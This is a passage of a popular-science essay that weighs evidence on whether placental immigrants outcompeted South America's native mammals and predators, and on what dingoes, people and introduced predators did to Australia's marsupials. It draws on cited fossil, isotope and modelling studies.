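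These losses also produced the fourth mechanism, a smaller pool of southern genera that could migrate. By the Pleistocene, when most of the crossing took place, the south had half as many native genera as the north. If the same fraction emigrates from a pool of 100 genera and a pool of 50, twice as many leave the larger pool, even if the animals in both are equally capable.

Southern mammals declined both because their genera went extinct faster and because new genera appeared more slowly. Between the late Miocene and the Pliocene, their net diversification rate (new genera minus extinct ones) fell from +0.04 to −0.20 per genus per million years. Faster extinction accounts for 0.15 of that drop, and the slower appearance of new genera accounts for the other 0.09.

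The last row of the table is the hardest to reconcile with Moravec. In the Pleistocene, the number of immigrant genera in South America roughly quadrupled, but native extinction fell to 0.18, about the same as in North America. If the immigrants were driving the natives out, native extinction should have risen. A defender of competition could reply that the weakest natives had already died out, but then something had removed them before most of their supposed competitors arrived.

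### How far to trust the rates

The model gives one average extinction rate for the whole Pliocene interval, which is 2.7 million years long. If extinctions were spread evenly from 5.3 Ma, most happened before the northern mammals arrived, but a burst in the last few hundred thousand years of the interval might overlap with their arrival. The PNAS paper does not distinguish between the two patterns, although the dated layers of the Pampas help to separate them.

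Most of the fossils also come from the temperate south, especially Argentina, and few come from the tropics, where most of the continent's mammals live today. *Neotropical mammal diversity and the Great American Biotic Interchange* (Carrillo, Forasiepi and colleagues, 2015) found that tropical and temperate faunas already differed in the Miocene, so it's risky to assume that what happened in the Pampas also happened in the Amazon. Family trees built from DNA, which represent tropical animals better than the fossils do, suggest that more lineages moved north than south after about 6 million years ago. Asked in *QnAs with Juan Carrillo* (Azar, 2020) what had caused the southern extinctions, Carrillo said that nobody knew whether they had occurred across the whole continent.

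The 52 per cent fall may also be too large, because about half of the known native genera from the southern late Miocene come from a single rock formation beside the Paraná River. That formation may be unusually rich because the ancient delta had many habitats, or because people have collected there for more than a century. The team corrected for differences in sampling over time, but the Miocene peak may still be too high.

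The evidence that immigrants did equally well on both continents is much weaker than the evidence about extinction. In the Pliocene, northern immigrants in the south produced new genera at an estimated rate of 0.65, more than twice the 0.30 for southern immigrants in the north, but the ranges overlap (0.23 to 1.12 and 0.00 to 0.72). So few immigrant genera are known that the test could miss a large northern advantage. The older explanation, that northern immigrants diversified faster, has lost its support but has not been ruled out.

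### Cooling, drying and the Pampas

The faster extinction of southern natives still needs explaining. In the Pampas, 37 per cent of genera and 53 per cent of species disappeared at about 3.3 Ma. The losses begin just above a layer with traces of a meteorite impact, but Prevosti and colleagues consider the impact a weak explanation. They list six probable impacts in the region between 9.2 and 3.0 Ma, not all of them followed by a known wave of extinction. Geologists have found only two craters, and the other meteorites probably broke up in the air.

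Some researchers blame the climate. The rising Andes cut off moist air, and grasslands spread as the land to the east dried. By about 5 million years ago, the high plateau of Bolivia had almost reached its present height. The Chapadmalal animals still lived in warm savanna with palms. After 3.3 million years ago, the world cooled faster and ice sheets grew in the north, and those animals died out as temperatures fell sharply.

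The order of events supports this view. Before about 3 Ma, the only northern mammals securely known from the Pampas were raccoon relatives, mice and peccaries, and it is hard to see how they could have eliminated half the species there. Dogs and horses appear in the record just after the losses, though they may have arrived slightly before the losses ended, since a first fossil usually postdates the true arrival. Even so, *The Great American Biotic Interchange revisited* (Domingo, Tomassini et al., 2020) cites research suggesting that immigrants entered the Pampas gradually and at first made up an insignificant share of the animal life. In the competition equations, the newcomers' effect on the incumbents is a₁₂N₂, which is small when the number of newcomers, N₂, is small, even if each one is a strong competitor.

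The climate explanation is also incomplete, because the cooling was global but North American mammals lost only half as large a share of their genera as South American mammals did. Something must have made the southern mammals more vulnerable. One possible reason is that South America narrows towards the pole and has much less temperate land for animals to retreat into. The PNAS paper uses that difference in area to explain why the north had more genera, but nobody has shown that it also explains the difference in extinction.

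Researchers also disagree about which kind of climate change caused the extinctions. *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange* (Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by some of the same researchers that linked South American mammal extinctions to warm phases, not cold ones. The review itself studies migration. It compares the dates of 325 dispersal records, 245 of them for mammals, from 87 publications with past temperatures inferred from oxygen isotopes in marine sediments. Dispersal became more frequent as the world cooled, particularly in the last five million years, and most groups showed no clear preference for going north or south.

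That pattern would fit the idea that cold, dry periods opened a corridor of savanna through Central America, but it is weak evidence that cooling was the trigger, because the land bridge was forming over the same period and younger fossils are easier to find. The review's starting date of 23 Ma is also doubtful. The Miocene begins at 23 Ma, and when a publication said only "Miocene", the team entered the beginning and the end of the epoch as two records.

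### Did natives and newcomers eat the same food?

Domingo and colleagues looked for signs of competition in the animals' teeth. Trees, shrubs and many grasses use C₃ photosynthesis, while many grasses of warm, open country use C₄. C₄ plants contain slightly more of the heavy isotope carbon-13, and tooth enamel preserves the difference. The team analysed more than 400 samples from the Pampas, dating from about 9.5 million to 12,000 years ago.

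The native rodents, sloths and notoungulates (the ungulate group that includes *Toxodon*) began eating C₄ plants in the latest Miocene and early Pliocene, as C₄ grasses spread. Litopterns and the armadillo group mostly kept to C₃ plants. This happened before the main northern groups arrived, so the newcomers cannot have caused the change in diet. It also means that some natives could adapt. Before the grasses spread, the diets of different natives had overlapped more as conditions became drier, and the new food may have reduced competition among them.

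The northern horses, camels and elephant-like gomphotheres had flexible diets, ranging from only C₃ plants to a mixture of C₃ and C₄. Domingo and colleagues suggest that this helped them settle. At two late Pleistocene sites, some of the newcomers had partly separated from the natives. Deer fed in woodland, while the native *Toxodon* and giant sloths ate mixed vegetation in the open. One would expect this division where species overlap only partly and coexist.

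But isotopes measure niche overlap only roughly. Two animals with the same carbon signature may eat different plants, or the same plants at different heights. There are also no samples between about 4.3 Ma and the early Pleistocene, when the Chapadmalal animals disappeared. The natives at the late Pleistocene sites are the ones that survived, and their diets may have differed from those of the natives that didn't.

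The strongest recent support for competition comes from *Biotic dispersal and diversity dynamics in deep time*, a 2024 conference abstract. It reports an analysis of about 1,600 species over 66 million years, using simulations and deep learning to correct for gaps in the record. Arrivals from Africa and from North America each raised the total number of mammal species in South America, but native lineages declined both times. The abstract attributes these declines to "clade competition and partial replacement".

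If this is right, competition contributed, but the outcome was far from the one Moravec described. The continent gained more species than it lost, and the replacement was partial. Descendants of the newcomers from Africa were among the incumbents when the northerners came. The finding is also an association between diversity curves, which another factor could produce. Spreading grassland, for example, could have helped immigrants that tolerated dry country while harming natives that needed forest. And part of the natives' decline may have come from new species forming more slowly, not from extinctions.

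### Predation on naive prey

Carrillo and colleagues think predation explains the decline of the native ungulates better than competition does. The natives had evolved without cats or dogs and may have had no defence against them. Northern deer, camels and peccaries had lived with placental carnivores for millions of years. If the carnivores killed native ungulates more easily, the northern ungulates would have prospered without being any better at finding food. Faurby and Jens-Christian Svenning had made a similar argument in 2016.

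The PNAS paper provides some indirect evidence. The team compared the immigrants with genera drawn at random from the North American fauna. Even-toed ungulates, such as deer and camels, supplied 21 immigrant genera, about ten more than expected by chance. Carnivorans (cats, dogs, bears and their relatives) also supplied 21, about six more than expected. So predators and the prey that had lived alongside them were both overrepresented. But the paper acknowledges that northern ungulates might also have done well because they ate a wide range of plants or because they had left their parasites and diseases behind.

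The build of the native ungulates also suggests that they may have been easy to catch. *No evidence for parallel evolution of cursorial limb adaptations* found no sign that they evolved running legs as their habitats opened up, whereas North American ungulates developed longer, slimmer limbs. But such limbs also save energy on long journeys, so their absence doesn't prove that the natives were easy prey.

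Timing is a bigger problem for the predation hypothesis. The worst losses came in the Pliocene, before dogs and large cats are known from the Pampas. Some large native plant-eaters died out even earlier. *Metabolic skinflint or spendthrift?* lists astrapotheres, leontiniids and homalodotheres, some weighing up to three tonnes, as extinct by the end of the Miocene. Predation is a more plausible cause of losses that came later, when the carnivores were numerous, but *Toxodon* and *Macrauchenia* lived alongside them until the late Pleistocene.

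Carrillo also suggested that the immigrants may have carried parasites or diseases, which rarely leave traces in bones. He thought a combination of causes was likely, and in *The puzzling history of South American mammals* he called the reason for the disappearances an open question.

### The Mexican holding pen

The newest large study partly revives Simpson's idea that northern mammals had evolved under tougher conditions. In *A 10-million-year biogeographic holding pen primed the Great American Biotic Interchange* (*Science*, 2026), Tseng, Kahn and colleagues nearly doubled the usable fossil record of Mexican mammals, from 919 to 1,724 records of a genus at a particular site. They compared these with records from South America and from the United States and Canada over the past 12 million years.

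They identify three phases. From about 10 to 7 Ma, northern mammals accumulated and diversified in Mexico, which the team calls a holding pen, because almost none could cross the sea. From 7 to about 3 Ma, Mexico and South America gradually came to share more genera, though Mexico's links with the rest of North America grew faster. The well-known pulses of migration began about 2.8 Ma. If a land bridge had existed in the middle Miocene, as some geologists have proposed, whole communities should have crossed much earlier.

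Mammals in the holding pen tended to be larger than their relatives elsewhere and better adapted to dry country, which may have helped when South America dried out. Tseng and colleagues also point to the many earlier invasions of North America from Eurasia, and suggest that southern mammals' lack of flexibility may partly explain why they competed poorly. In Science News' *Mammals moving between the Americas stopped over in Mexico*, Alberto Boscaini, a palaeontologist in Buenos Aires who was not on the team, denies that the northerners were "biologically superior" and says they had acquired traits that happened to become useful.

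If drought was killing off a native mammal, a drought-tolerant immigrant could have taken its place without harming it. The study does not distinguish this from an immigrant outcompeting a native for food, because it tracks where genera lived and when they appeared and vanished, not whether one deprived another of anything.

Its South American results weaken the case for displacement. Native extinctions outnumbered originations between 7.9 and 6.9 Ma, when at most a few northern mammals had arrived, and the losses fell evenly across the native groups. The natives recovered between 4.9 and 3.9 Ma, with new genera of notoungulates, sloths and glyptodonts (giant relatives of armadillos). A second wave of extinctions followed between 3.9 and 2.9 Ma, mostly before the main migration. The team writes that the replacement "was not absolute" and sees support for palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij's idea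 that newcomers do best where earlier extinctions have thinned out the residents.

Popular accounts of the same paper give a simpler explanation. *10-million-year-long Mammal Layover in Mexico Primed the Pump*, published by the Natural History Museum of Los Angeles County, which three of the paper's authors list as an affiliation, says of the southern mammals that northern competitors "pushed them out". Smithsonian magazine's *Ancient North American Mammals May Have Gathered in Mexico* likewise reports that the northerners outcompeted the southerners once the bridge had formed. The Conversation errs in the opposite direction by suggesting that the native ungulates and their supposed competitors probably never met. Carrillo and colleagues count eight genera of notoungulates and five of litopterns in the early and middle Pleistocene, when horses, camels and deer were already living in South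 America.

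## What ended South America's native mammal predators

Moravec's comparison fits South America's predators better than its other mammals. For most of the past 65 million years, the continent's main meat-eating mammals were the sparassodonts, which were metatherians. Today they are cats, dogs, bears and weasels, which are all placentals. Placentals did replace metatherians as the main predators, but the question remains whether they caused the metatherians' decline.

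Sparassodonts ranged in weight from about 250 grams to about 200 kilograms. *Diversity and disparity of sparassodonts (Metatheria)* (Croft, Engelman and colleagues, 2018) compared their teeth with those of other predators and found that most sparassodonts resembled mammals that live almost entirely on meat. At Santa Cruz in Patagonia, the richest fossil site, all 11 species seem to have eaten this way. In predator communities on other continents, a third to a half of the species have more mixed diets. Sparassodonts were also never very diverse. North America usually had at least twice as many genera of carnivorans (the order of cats, dogs and bears) and their close relatives.

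The last large sparassodont was *Thylacosmilus*, which weighed about 120 kilograms and had long, sabre-like upper canines. It is traditionally compared with *Smilodon*, the sabre-toothed cat, which evolved its sabres independently. Simpson and others took such resemblances as a sign that carnivorans had outcompeted sparassodonts and driven them extinct.

### Which carnivorans arrived when

*The Evolution of South American Carnivore Fauna* describes carnivorans arriving in stages. Raccoon relatives appear first, in the late Miocene, followed by foxes and weasel relatives at the end of the Pliocene. Cats, bears and large dogs appear only in the Pleistocene.

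In *The Evolution of the Cenozoic Terrestrial Mammalian Predator Guild in South America*, Prevosti, Forasiepi and Zimicz (2011) checked whether similar species from the two groups had ever lived at the same time. They counted the known species in each interval and estimated body weights, mostly from teeth. They inferred diet from how much of a back tooth was suited to grinding and how much to slicing; cats have almost no grinding surface, while bears have a great deal.

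| Interval | Sparassodont species | Carnivoran species | Types of carnivoran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late Miocene | 7 (4 large, 3 small) | 4 | Small omnivores related to raccoons |
| Early Pliocene | 2 (1 large, 1 small) | 1 | A small omnivore related to raccoons |
| Chapadmalal fauna, Pliocene | 2 (*Thylacosmilus* and the small *Borhyaenidium*) | 3 | Omnivores related to raccoons, 2 of them large |
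| Late Pliocene to earliest Pleistocene | 0 | 2 or 3 | Mostly small foxes and weasel relatives |
| Early Pleistocene | 0 | 19 | 9 large species, with the first cats and bears |

The two groups overlapped for several million years, but the carnivorans of that time were omnivores and nearly all the sparassodonts were meat specialists. The one exception, *Stylocynus*, was much bigger than the early raccoon relatives and would probably have dominated them. It disappears from the fossil record more than two million years before the giant, bear-like raccoon relative *Chapalmalania* appears.

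The carnivorans that did resemble sparassodonts came later. Prevosti and his co-authors found a gap of about 0.8 million years between the last small sparassodont and the first small carnivoran that specialized in meat, a relative of weasels. The gap between the two sabre-tooths, *Thylacosmilus* and *Smilodon*, was 1.2 to 2 million years, so on this evidence they never met.

The differences in diet and the gaps in time are better evidence against competition than the diversity curves are. On the curves, sparassodonts dwindle from about the time the first carnivorans appear, which looks like a double wedge. Prevosti and colleagues object that both groups then declined together in the early Pliocene, which simple competition would not predict. That objection is weak because palaeontologists know 36 fossil sites from the late Miocene interval but only eight from the next one, so both groups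 may seem to shrink partly because there are fewer places to find them.

### A decline that began before the carnivorans came

If sparassodonts were already dying out before any carnivoran arrived, something else must have started their decline. *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators (Metatheria, Sparassodonta)* (Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti, 2022) used birth–death models to estimate when sparassodont species began to go extinct faster than new ones appeared.

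The researchers organized 352 fossils from 66 species into four datasets to test whether the result depended on how they counted. The first recorded each species once per layer and site, and the second counted every specimen. The third used coarser dates, and the fourth counted genera instead of species. All three species datasets showed a net decline from about 17 million years ago, and species never again appeared faster than they went extinct. The genus dataset showed extinction rising from about 16 million years ago.

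The decline had already lasted ten million years when the first raccoon relatives arrived at about 7 Ma, and it continued for about four million more. The estimated extinction rate did not rise when they arrived. Pino, Vallejos-Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *Regional landscape change triggered by Andean uplift*, found a similar history using the same kind of model. In their analysis, sparassodonts gained species only slightly faster than they lost them until the middle Miocene, when extinction increased. With so small a surplus, even a small increase in extinction can make a clade start shrinking.

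The date of 17 Ma is less certain than the agreement suggests. It falls close to the end of the exceptionally rich Santa Cruz record, while the early part of the late Miocene has only one well-sampled site. The models correct for missing fossils, but they cannot easily correct fully for a change from very good to very poor sampling. Croft and colleagues, who studied the variety of tooth shapes as well as the number of genera, thought the decline more likely began after the middle Miocene, or even after the Miocene ended. If the latest of those dates is right, the raccoon relatives were already in South America when the decline began.

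### Prey, mountains and sea level

Tarquini and his co-authors then tested which factors were associated with the appearance and extinction of species. They used the first two datasets and only species that arose after 30 Ma, because older fossils are too scarce. The model gives each factor a weight from 0 to 1, and the team counted anything above 0.5 as a real association. These are some of the results:

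| Factor | Association | Weight when counting occurrences | Weight when counting specimens |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sparassodont species | Fewer new sparassodont species | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| More species of litopterns | More new species | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| More species of litopterns | Less extinction | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| More species of rodents | More new species | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| More carbon dioxide in the air | More new species | 0.64 | 0.52 |
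| Higher sea level | Fewer new species | 0.57 | Not significant |
| Higher Eastern Puna, part of the Andes | More extinction | Not significant | 0.57 |
| More carnivorans, terror birds or carnivorous opossums | None found | Not significant | Not significant |

The strongest association by far is with the sparassodonts' own diversity. New species appeared more slowly when many already existed, perhaps because few niches were free. If so, the clearest sign of competition in the analysis is among the sparassodonts themselves. Tarquini and colleagues also give a geographical explanation, that species with small ranges are less likely to be split in two by a new barrier.

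The associations with prey make biological sense. One fossil of the sparassodont *Lycopsis* had broken rodent bones and teeth in its gut. Litopterns and notoungulates, the native hoofed mammals, lost species from the middle Miocene onward, and the large rodents from the early Pliocene. But the same cooling may have harmed both predators and prey, in which case the loss of prey didn't cause the predators' decline.

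Another possible cause is the rise of the Andes, which dried out the land to their east. The mountains had reached half their present height by about 20 Ma, and the first signs of drying in the Miocene date from at least 15 Ma. Pino and colleagues consider the resulting change of landscape the main cause of the extinction, and suggest that sparassodonts were too specialized to adapt. Prevosti, Forasiepi and Zimicz had earlier pointed out that the uplift does not easily explain why sparassodonts disappeared from the whole continent, because different parts of the Andes rose at different times and their effects on climate differed by region.

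Both teams that included Prevosti suggest that metatherian physiology made sparassodonts more vulnerable. Living marsupials do most of their growing on milk, so their mothers need reliable food and water for a long time. Nobody knows whether sparassodonts were equally sensitive to shortages. New meat-eating opossum species evolved in the same period, even though opossums raise their young this way.

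These explanations also have problems. Many of the weights are barely above 0.5, and several associations appear in only one dataset. Carbon dioxide and sea level both fell over the long run, but in the model falling carbon dioxide would have slowed the appearance of new species, while falling sea level would have sped it up. López-Aguirre, Archer and colleagues (2017) reached a different conclusion in *Extinction of South American sparassodontans (Metatheria)*, using multiple regression, which relates one quantity to several others at once. They tested four hypotheses and favoured ecological interactions other than competition. Sparassodont diversity tracked that of opossums, native ungulates, and the rodents and monkeys descended from African immigrants. Croft and colleagues note that it is unclear what these interactions were.

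Researchers don't agree on which sparassodonts were most at risk. Prevosti, Forasiepi and Zimicz argued that large sparassodonts specialized for eating meat were especially prone to extinction, as large meat specialists are among carnivorans. In the later analysis by Tarquini and colleagues, large species lasted longer than small ones.

### Could *Thylacosmilus* and *Smilodon* have shared a climate?

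Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile (2024), in *No evidence for niche competition*, used a climate model to estimate temperature and rainfall for the places and times that fossils of the sabre-tooths *Thylacosmilus* and two species of *Smilodon* come from. They then measured how much the animals' climates overlapped, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical).

The overlap with *Smilodon fatalis* was 0.34, which is higher than chance would produce, but all the *Thylacosmilus* fossils in the study come from Argentina, where nobody has found *S. fatalis*. The overlap with *Smilodon populator*, which was widespread in South America, was 0.10, no higher than chance would produce. The team concluded that *Thylacosmilus* probably did not live alongside either cat.

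This adds little to the evidence from dates. The main comparison used only 12 fossil records of *Thylacosmilus*, 10 of *S. fatalis* and 6 of *S. populator*, spread over two million years. The climate estimates cover squares about 100 kilometres across, and the team acknowledges that many of the fossil dates are inaccurate. Two predators that live in the same climate also don't necessarily compete, because they can hunt different prey. A low overlap may only mean that the climate changed between the time of *Thylacosmilus* and the time of *Smilodon*.

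Freitas-Oliveira and colleagues also found that *Thylacosmilus* lived in a narrower range of climates than *Smilodon* by most measures, and suggest that this made it vulnerable to climate change. But the twenty *Thylacosmilus* records all come from one country, which would tend to make its range look narrow even if it wasn't.

### Terror birds and carnivorous opossums

Sparassodonts might also have competed with South America's terror birds, flightless hunters with large hooked beaks, some at least as heavy as a person. In 1990 Larry Marshall and Richard Cifelli suggested that as open country spread, these fast-running birds displaced the large sparassodonts, few of which were built for running.

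The diversity curves don't support the idea that terror birds outcompeted the sparassodonts. Prevosti and colleagues counted at most six species of terror bird in any interval. The birds peaked at about the same times as the sparassodonts and declined with them. In a master's thesis, *Untangling the Causes of Terror Birds Extinction (Cariamiformes, Phorusrhacidae)*, González Bravo (2025) looked for the reverse effect, of sparassodonts on terror birds. New species of terror bird appeared faster when there were more sparassodonts, the opposite of what competition would produce. The birds may have scavenged from sparassodont kills, or both groups may have responded to the same environment.

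The thesis did find signs that carnivorans and opossums raised the terror birds' extinction rate. But the weight for carnivorans was 0.501, just over the threshold, while the weight for carbon dioxide was 0.499, just under it. That difference is too small to show that carnivorans mattered and carbon dioxide did not, and the estimated effect of carnivorans was also very weak. One terror bird, *Titanis*, even spread into North America, where carnivorans were already numerous.

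Opossums are more plausible competitors for the last small sparassodonts, which weighed about one or two kilograms. From the late Miocene, several opossums evolved to eat meat and lived in the same region. Some were much smaller than the sparassodonts. Others were as large or larger, but their teeth had more grinding surface, and Prevosti and colleagues infer that they ate less meat. In *Avoiding competition*, Zimicz (2014) also attributes the small sparassodonts' extinction to environmental change.

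The argument from teeth is weaker for opossums than for raccoons. The living opossum *Lutreolina* has enough grinding surface on its teeth to be classed as an omnivore by the same measure, yet it eats mostly small mammals, birds, reptiles, fish and insects. The diets of fossil opossums may therefore have overlapped more with those of small sparassodonts than the measure suggests. If opossums did outcompete them, placental superiority cannot explain the replacement, because both groups were metatherians.

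### Has anyone ruled out competition?

The fossil record is thinnest for the period that matters most, between the last known sparassodonts, in the Chapadmalal fauna, and the first known large cats, in the early Pleistocene. Prevosti and colleagues list only six fossil sites for this interval of about 1.4 million years. Sparassodonts could have survived into it, or cats could have arrived during it, without anyone having found their fossils.

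Prevosti and colleagues reply that collectors have searched the Chapadmalal cliffs for over a century and found *Thylacosmilus* and raccoon relatives but no cats. Earlier reports of cats there turned out to be wrong. The few later sites do contain foxes and weasel relatives. *Smilodon* is one of the most common carnivorans in Pleistocene rocks, so it should have turned up in the earlier layers if it was there. This argument is good for Argentina but reveals little about the tropics, where animals from the north would have arrived first and where few fossils of this age are known.

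The gap between small sparassodonts and weasel relatives is less certain. According to the newer dates from the Pampas, the Chapadmalal fauna lasted until about 3.04 million years ago, and the oldest known weasel relatives there may be 2.9 million years old. If small sparassodonts survived to the end of that fauna, the gap could be as short as 140,000 years, and the two may well have met.

The early raccoon relatives may also have been more formidable than their kinship with raccoons suggests. Prevosti, Forasiepi and Zimicz classed *Cyonasua* as small (under 7 kilograms), but González Bravo cites estimates of 3 to 24 kilograms and evidence that it ate more meat than most of its living relatives. It could have eaten some of the same prey as the smaller sparassodonts, or killed their young.

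The statistical test could easily have missed such an effect. Carnivorans reached South America only about 7 Ma, and no more than four known species lived there at once before the last sparassodonts died. Nearly all the growth in carnivoran diversity came after sparassodonts were extinct. The model also included prey as a separate factor, so if newcomers had harmed sparassodonts by reducing their prey, the model might have attributed the damage to the loss of prey. *The rise and fall of notoungulates* does link faster extinction in that group of native plant-eaters to both the arrival of placental carnivores and the rise of the Andes.

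The evidence therefore comes close to refuting the classic claim that *Smilodon* and other large carnivorans displaced *Thylacosmilus*, at least in Argentina. For the small sparassodonts, and for the tropics, researchers have not found evidence of competition, but they have not ruled it out. Even if weasels or cats arrived in time to compete, they could have eliminated only the last few sparassodont species. Palaeontologists know of just two from the Chapadmalal fauna, out of at least 66 in the group's history.

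## What placental arrivals did to Australia's marsupials

Moravec wrote that South America before the land bridge resembled present-day Australia, which makes Australia a second test of his rule. *An emerging consensus in the evolution, phylogeny and systematics of marsupials* (Eldridge, Beck and colleagues, 2019) counts at least 248 marsupial species still living in Australia, New Guinea and the nearby islands. Placentals have reached Australia several times, first by air and sea and later in people's boats, so the marsupials did not survive simply because the sea kept placentals out.

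### Bats, rodents and a disputed fossil

The oldest evidence comes from 54.6-million-year-old fossils at Murgon in Queensland. They include some of the oldest known marsupials, one of the oldest known bats, and *Tingamarra*, which its describers identified in 1992 as a ground-living placental, though others dispute this. If it was a placental, placentals once lived on the ground beside Australia's marsupials and died out, while the marsupials survived. *Why are There Fewer Marsupials than Placentals?* (Sánchez-Villagra, 2012) suggests that future finds may show that marsupials there "had the upper hand". But Murgon is the only Australian site with mammals from this period, so nobody knows when or why *Tingamarra*'s lineage disappeared. Its loss would be no better evidence of marsupial superiority than the loss of the sparassodonts is of placental superiority.

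We can't learn much from the bats either. No marsupial has ever evolved powered flight, so bats and marsupials probably overlapped little in how they fed.

Rodents are a better test. They crossed the sea from Asia several million years ago and gave rise to desert hopping-mice, stick-nest rats, rabbit-rats and many other species, most found nowhere else. Rodents also diversified after reaching South America, but in Australia a great variety of marsupials survived alongside them. This may be because their niches overlap only partly, since many small marsupials eat insects and many rodents eat seeds and leaves. The fossil record of small mammals is patchy, so the rodents could have eliminated a few marsupial species without leaving a trace. But they did not eliminate almost all the marsupials, which is what Moravec's rule would predict if placentals were the superior competitors.

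### The dingo and two missing predators

The next placental, the dingo, came with people. It descends from Asian dogs, and at about the time it appeared, mainland Australia lost its two largest marsupial predators. One was the thylacine, a striped, dog-like hunter of about 20 kilograms. The other was the Tasmanian devil, which weighs about 8 kilograms and eats a lot of carrion. (Australia's giant marsupials had died out tens of thousands of years earlier, after humans arrived.)

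Thylacines and devils both survived in Tasmania, which the rising sea had cut off about 14,000 years ago and which dingoes never reached. Devils still live there, but the last known thylacine died in 1936, after Europeans had hunted the species for bounties.

Most researchers long thought the dingo had arrived 5,000 to 4,000 years ago, based on charcoal found near dingo bones in southern Australia, plus several centuries for dingoes to spread there from the north. Balme, O'Connor and Fallon dated the bones themselves and got a later result (*New dates on dingo bones from Madura Cave provide oldest firm evidence*, 2018). White, Saltre and colleagues published 44 new dates for thylacines and devils and used them to estimate when each disappeared (*High-quality fossil dates support a synchronous, Late Holocene extinction*, 2018). *Dingoes, companions in life and death* gives the date of a second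 early dingo.

| Event on the Australian mainland | Likely range, in years ago |
|---|---|
| Last thylacines | 3,281–3,170 |
| Last devils | 3,224–3,131 |
| Oldest directly dated dingo, Madura Cave | 3,348–3,081 |
| Second-oldest directly dated dingo, Koonalda Cave | 3,259–3,022 |

The ranges overlap, so these dates cannot show that dingoes came first. Balme and her co-authors think the Madura dingo lived soon after the species arrived, because Aboriginal people probably adopted the tame dogs and spread them quickly. Cats, which people also carried, took only about 70 years to cross the continent. But the two oldest bones come from the far south, and few dates come from the north, where dingoes must have landed. *Genetic structure and common ancestry expose the dingo-dog hybrid myth* also cites evidence from ancient DNA that people brought dingoes more than once. The first dingoes in Australia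 may therefore be older than any bone yet dated.

### Dingoes, people or drought?

Dingoes could have harmed thylacines by killing them or by eating their prey. Letnic, Fillios and Crowther (2012), in *Could Direct Killing by Larger Dingoes Have Caused the Extinction*, measured 24 thylacine and 21 dingo specimens from Western Australia and estimated their weights from the thickness of the limb bones. The dingoes were heavier on average. The largest thylacines, presumably males, were as heavy as the dingoes, but some of the smallest, presumably females, were less than half the size of a dingo. Sceptics had objected that thylacines were too big for dingoes to kill, but they based this on Tasmanian thylacines.

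Losing breeding females would have been especially damaging. But carnivores most often kill other carnivores when they are two to five times their victim's size, and only the smallest thylacines were close to half the size of a dingo.

Letnic and colleagues doubt that competition for food was the main cause, though they think it may have been considerable. Marsupial carnivores have lower metabolic rates than placental ones, so a dingo probably needed more food than a thylacine of the same size. One dingo might therefore count as more than one thylacine in the competition equations. But a larger appetite is also a handicap when food runs short, so the dingo's metabolism was not obviously "more effective", to use Moravec's phrase.

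The dingo's arrival was also only one of several changes. From about 5,000 years ago, Australia's climate became drier and droughts more frequent, as the El Niño cycle in the Pacific strengthened. The human population grew, and people developed new hunting tools. The dingo never reached Tasmania, but Tasmania also had more reliable rain and shows no sign of the same population growth. All three suspected causes were weak or absent there, so comparing it with the mainland can't isolate the dingo's effect.

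Prowse, Johnson and colleagues (2014), in *An ecological regime shift resulting from disrupted predator–prey interactions in Holocene Australia*, compared the three explanations with a computer model. It simulated rain, vegetation, kangaroos and four predators (thylacines, devils, dingoes and people) from 5,500 to 200 years ago. Each predator caught kangaroos at this rate:

f = aN / (1 + cF + c₁C₁ + c₂C₂ + …)

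N is the density of kangaroos, and a is how readily the predator finds and catches them. The other terms represent time lost to interference. F is the density of the predator's own species, C₁ and C₂ are the densities of its rivals, and each c is how much time their presence wastes. Rivals can reduce a predator's catch by getting in its way or by eating kangaroos, which lowers N. In the model, dingoes and people could also kill thylacines and devils directly.

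Nobody can measure these quantities for the past, so the team ran the model 100,000 times with different values, including or leaving out dingoes, climate change and human population growth. They discarded runs in which kangaroos or newly arrived dingoes died out, or the marsupial predators died out too early. Of the 6,130 that remained, 993 ended with both predators extinct by the time Europeans arrived. Human population growth featured in 80 per cent of those 993 runs, climate change in 44 per cent and dingoes in 16 per cent. Dingoes alone caused both extinctions in only 5 per cent of the runs that tested them.

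Humans affected thylacines and devils mainly by competing with them. How efficiently people hunted kangaroos mattered more than how readily they killed the two predators. If the model is right, a growing human population outcompeted animals that people had shared the continent with for tens of thousands of years.

The model makes this result more likely, however, because its only prey are kangaroos, so the predators' diets overlap almost completely. Real thylacines may have eaten smaller animals. *Functional ecological convergence between the thylacine and small prey-focused canids* found that thylacine skulls were more like those of jackals and South American foxes than those of wolves and dogs, and were suited to prey weighing less than 45 per cent as much as the thylacine itself.

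The later dates are a bigger problem. Prowse and colleagues counted a run as successful if the extinctions happened any time between 4,000 years ago and European settlement. Thylacines died out between 4,000 and 3,000 years ago in only 21 per cent of the successful runs, and devils in 11 per cent. We now know that both disappeared about 3,200 years ago. At the model's growth rate, the human population had only about doubled by then, but had grown nearly sevenfold by the time Europeans arrived.

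Runs with dingoes tended to produce faster extinctions, so a stricter test might support dingoes as the cause more strongly than the published percentages do. But the model introduces dingoes 4,000 years ago. If they arrived about 3,300 years ago, they had only a century or so to cause the extinctions. Rerunning the model with the new dates would show which correction matters more.

DNA also suggests a sudden collapse. White, Mitchell and Austin, in *Ancient mitochondrial genomes reveal the demographic history and phylogeography*, sequenced DNA from 51 thylacines and found no sign that the population in Western Australia was shrinking before it vanished. The same was true in Tasmania, where the species died out within 150 years of European arrival, so a rapid loss apparently leaves no trace in this kind of DNA. They think climate change contributed on the mainland, partly because devils in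 Tasmania, which had no dingoes, also declined about 3,200 years ago, though the devils recovered.

The three suspected causes came too close together in time for anyone to separate their effects confidently. Even if dingoes were the only cause, they eliminated only two species from the mainland. Kangaroos, possums, bandicoots and many other marsupials continued to live beside them for three thousand years.

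### Cats and foxes

Europeans brought cats in 1788 and established foxes in the 1870s. Cats now live throughout Australia and foxes in about 70 per cent of it, though not in Tasmania or the tropical north. Woinarski, Legge and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe*, report that at least 40 of Australia's roughly 340 mammal species have died out since 1788. That is more than a third of the world's modern mammal extinctions. (Counts vary, partly because taxonomists keep dividing species. Six of the 40 are recently named or redefined.)

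Their list also gives causes for extinctions that they think had little to do with cats or foxes. For example, hunting or disease finished off the thylacine, and rising seas swamped the island home of a rodent called the Bramble Cay melomys. The losses divide up as follows:

| Group | Species lost | Other or unknown cause | Cats or foxes suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsupials | 23 | 2 | 21 |
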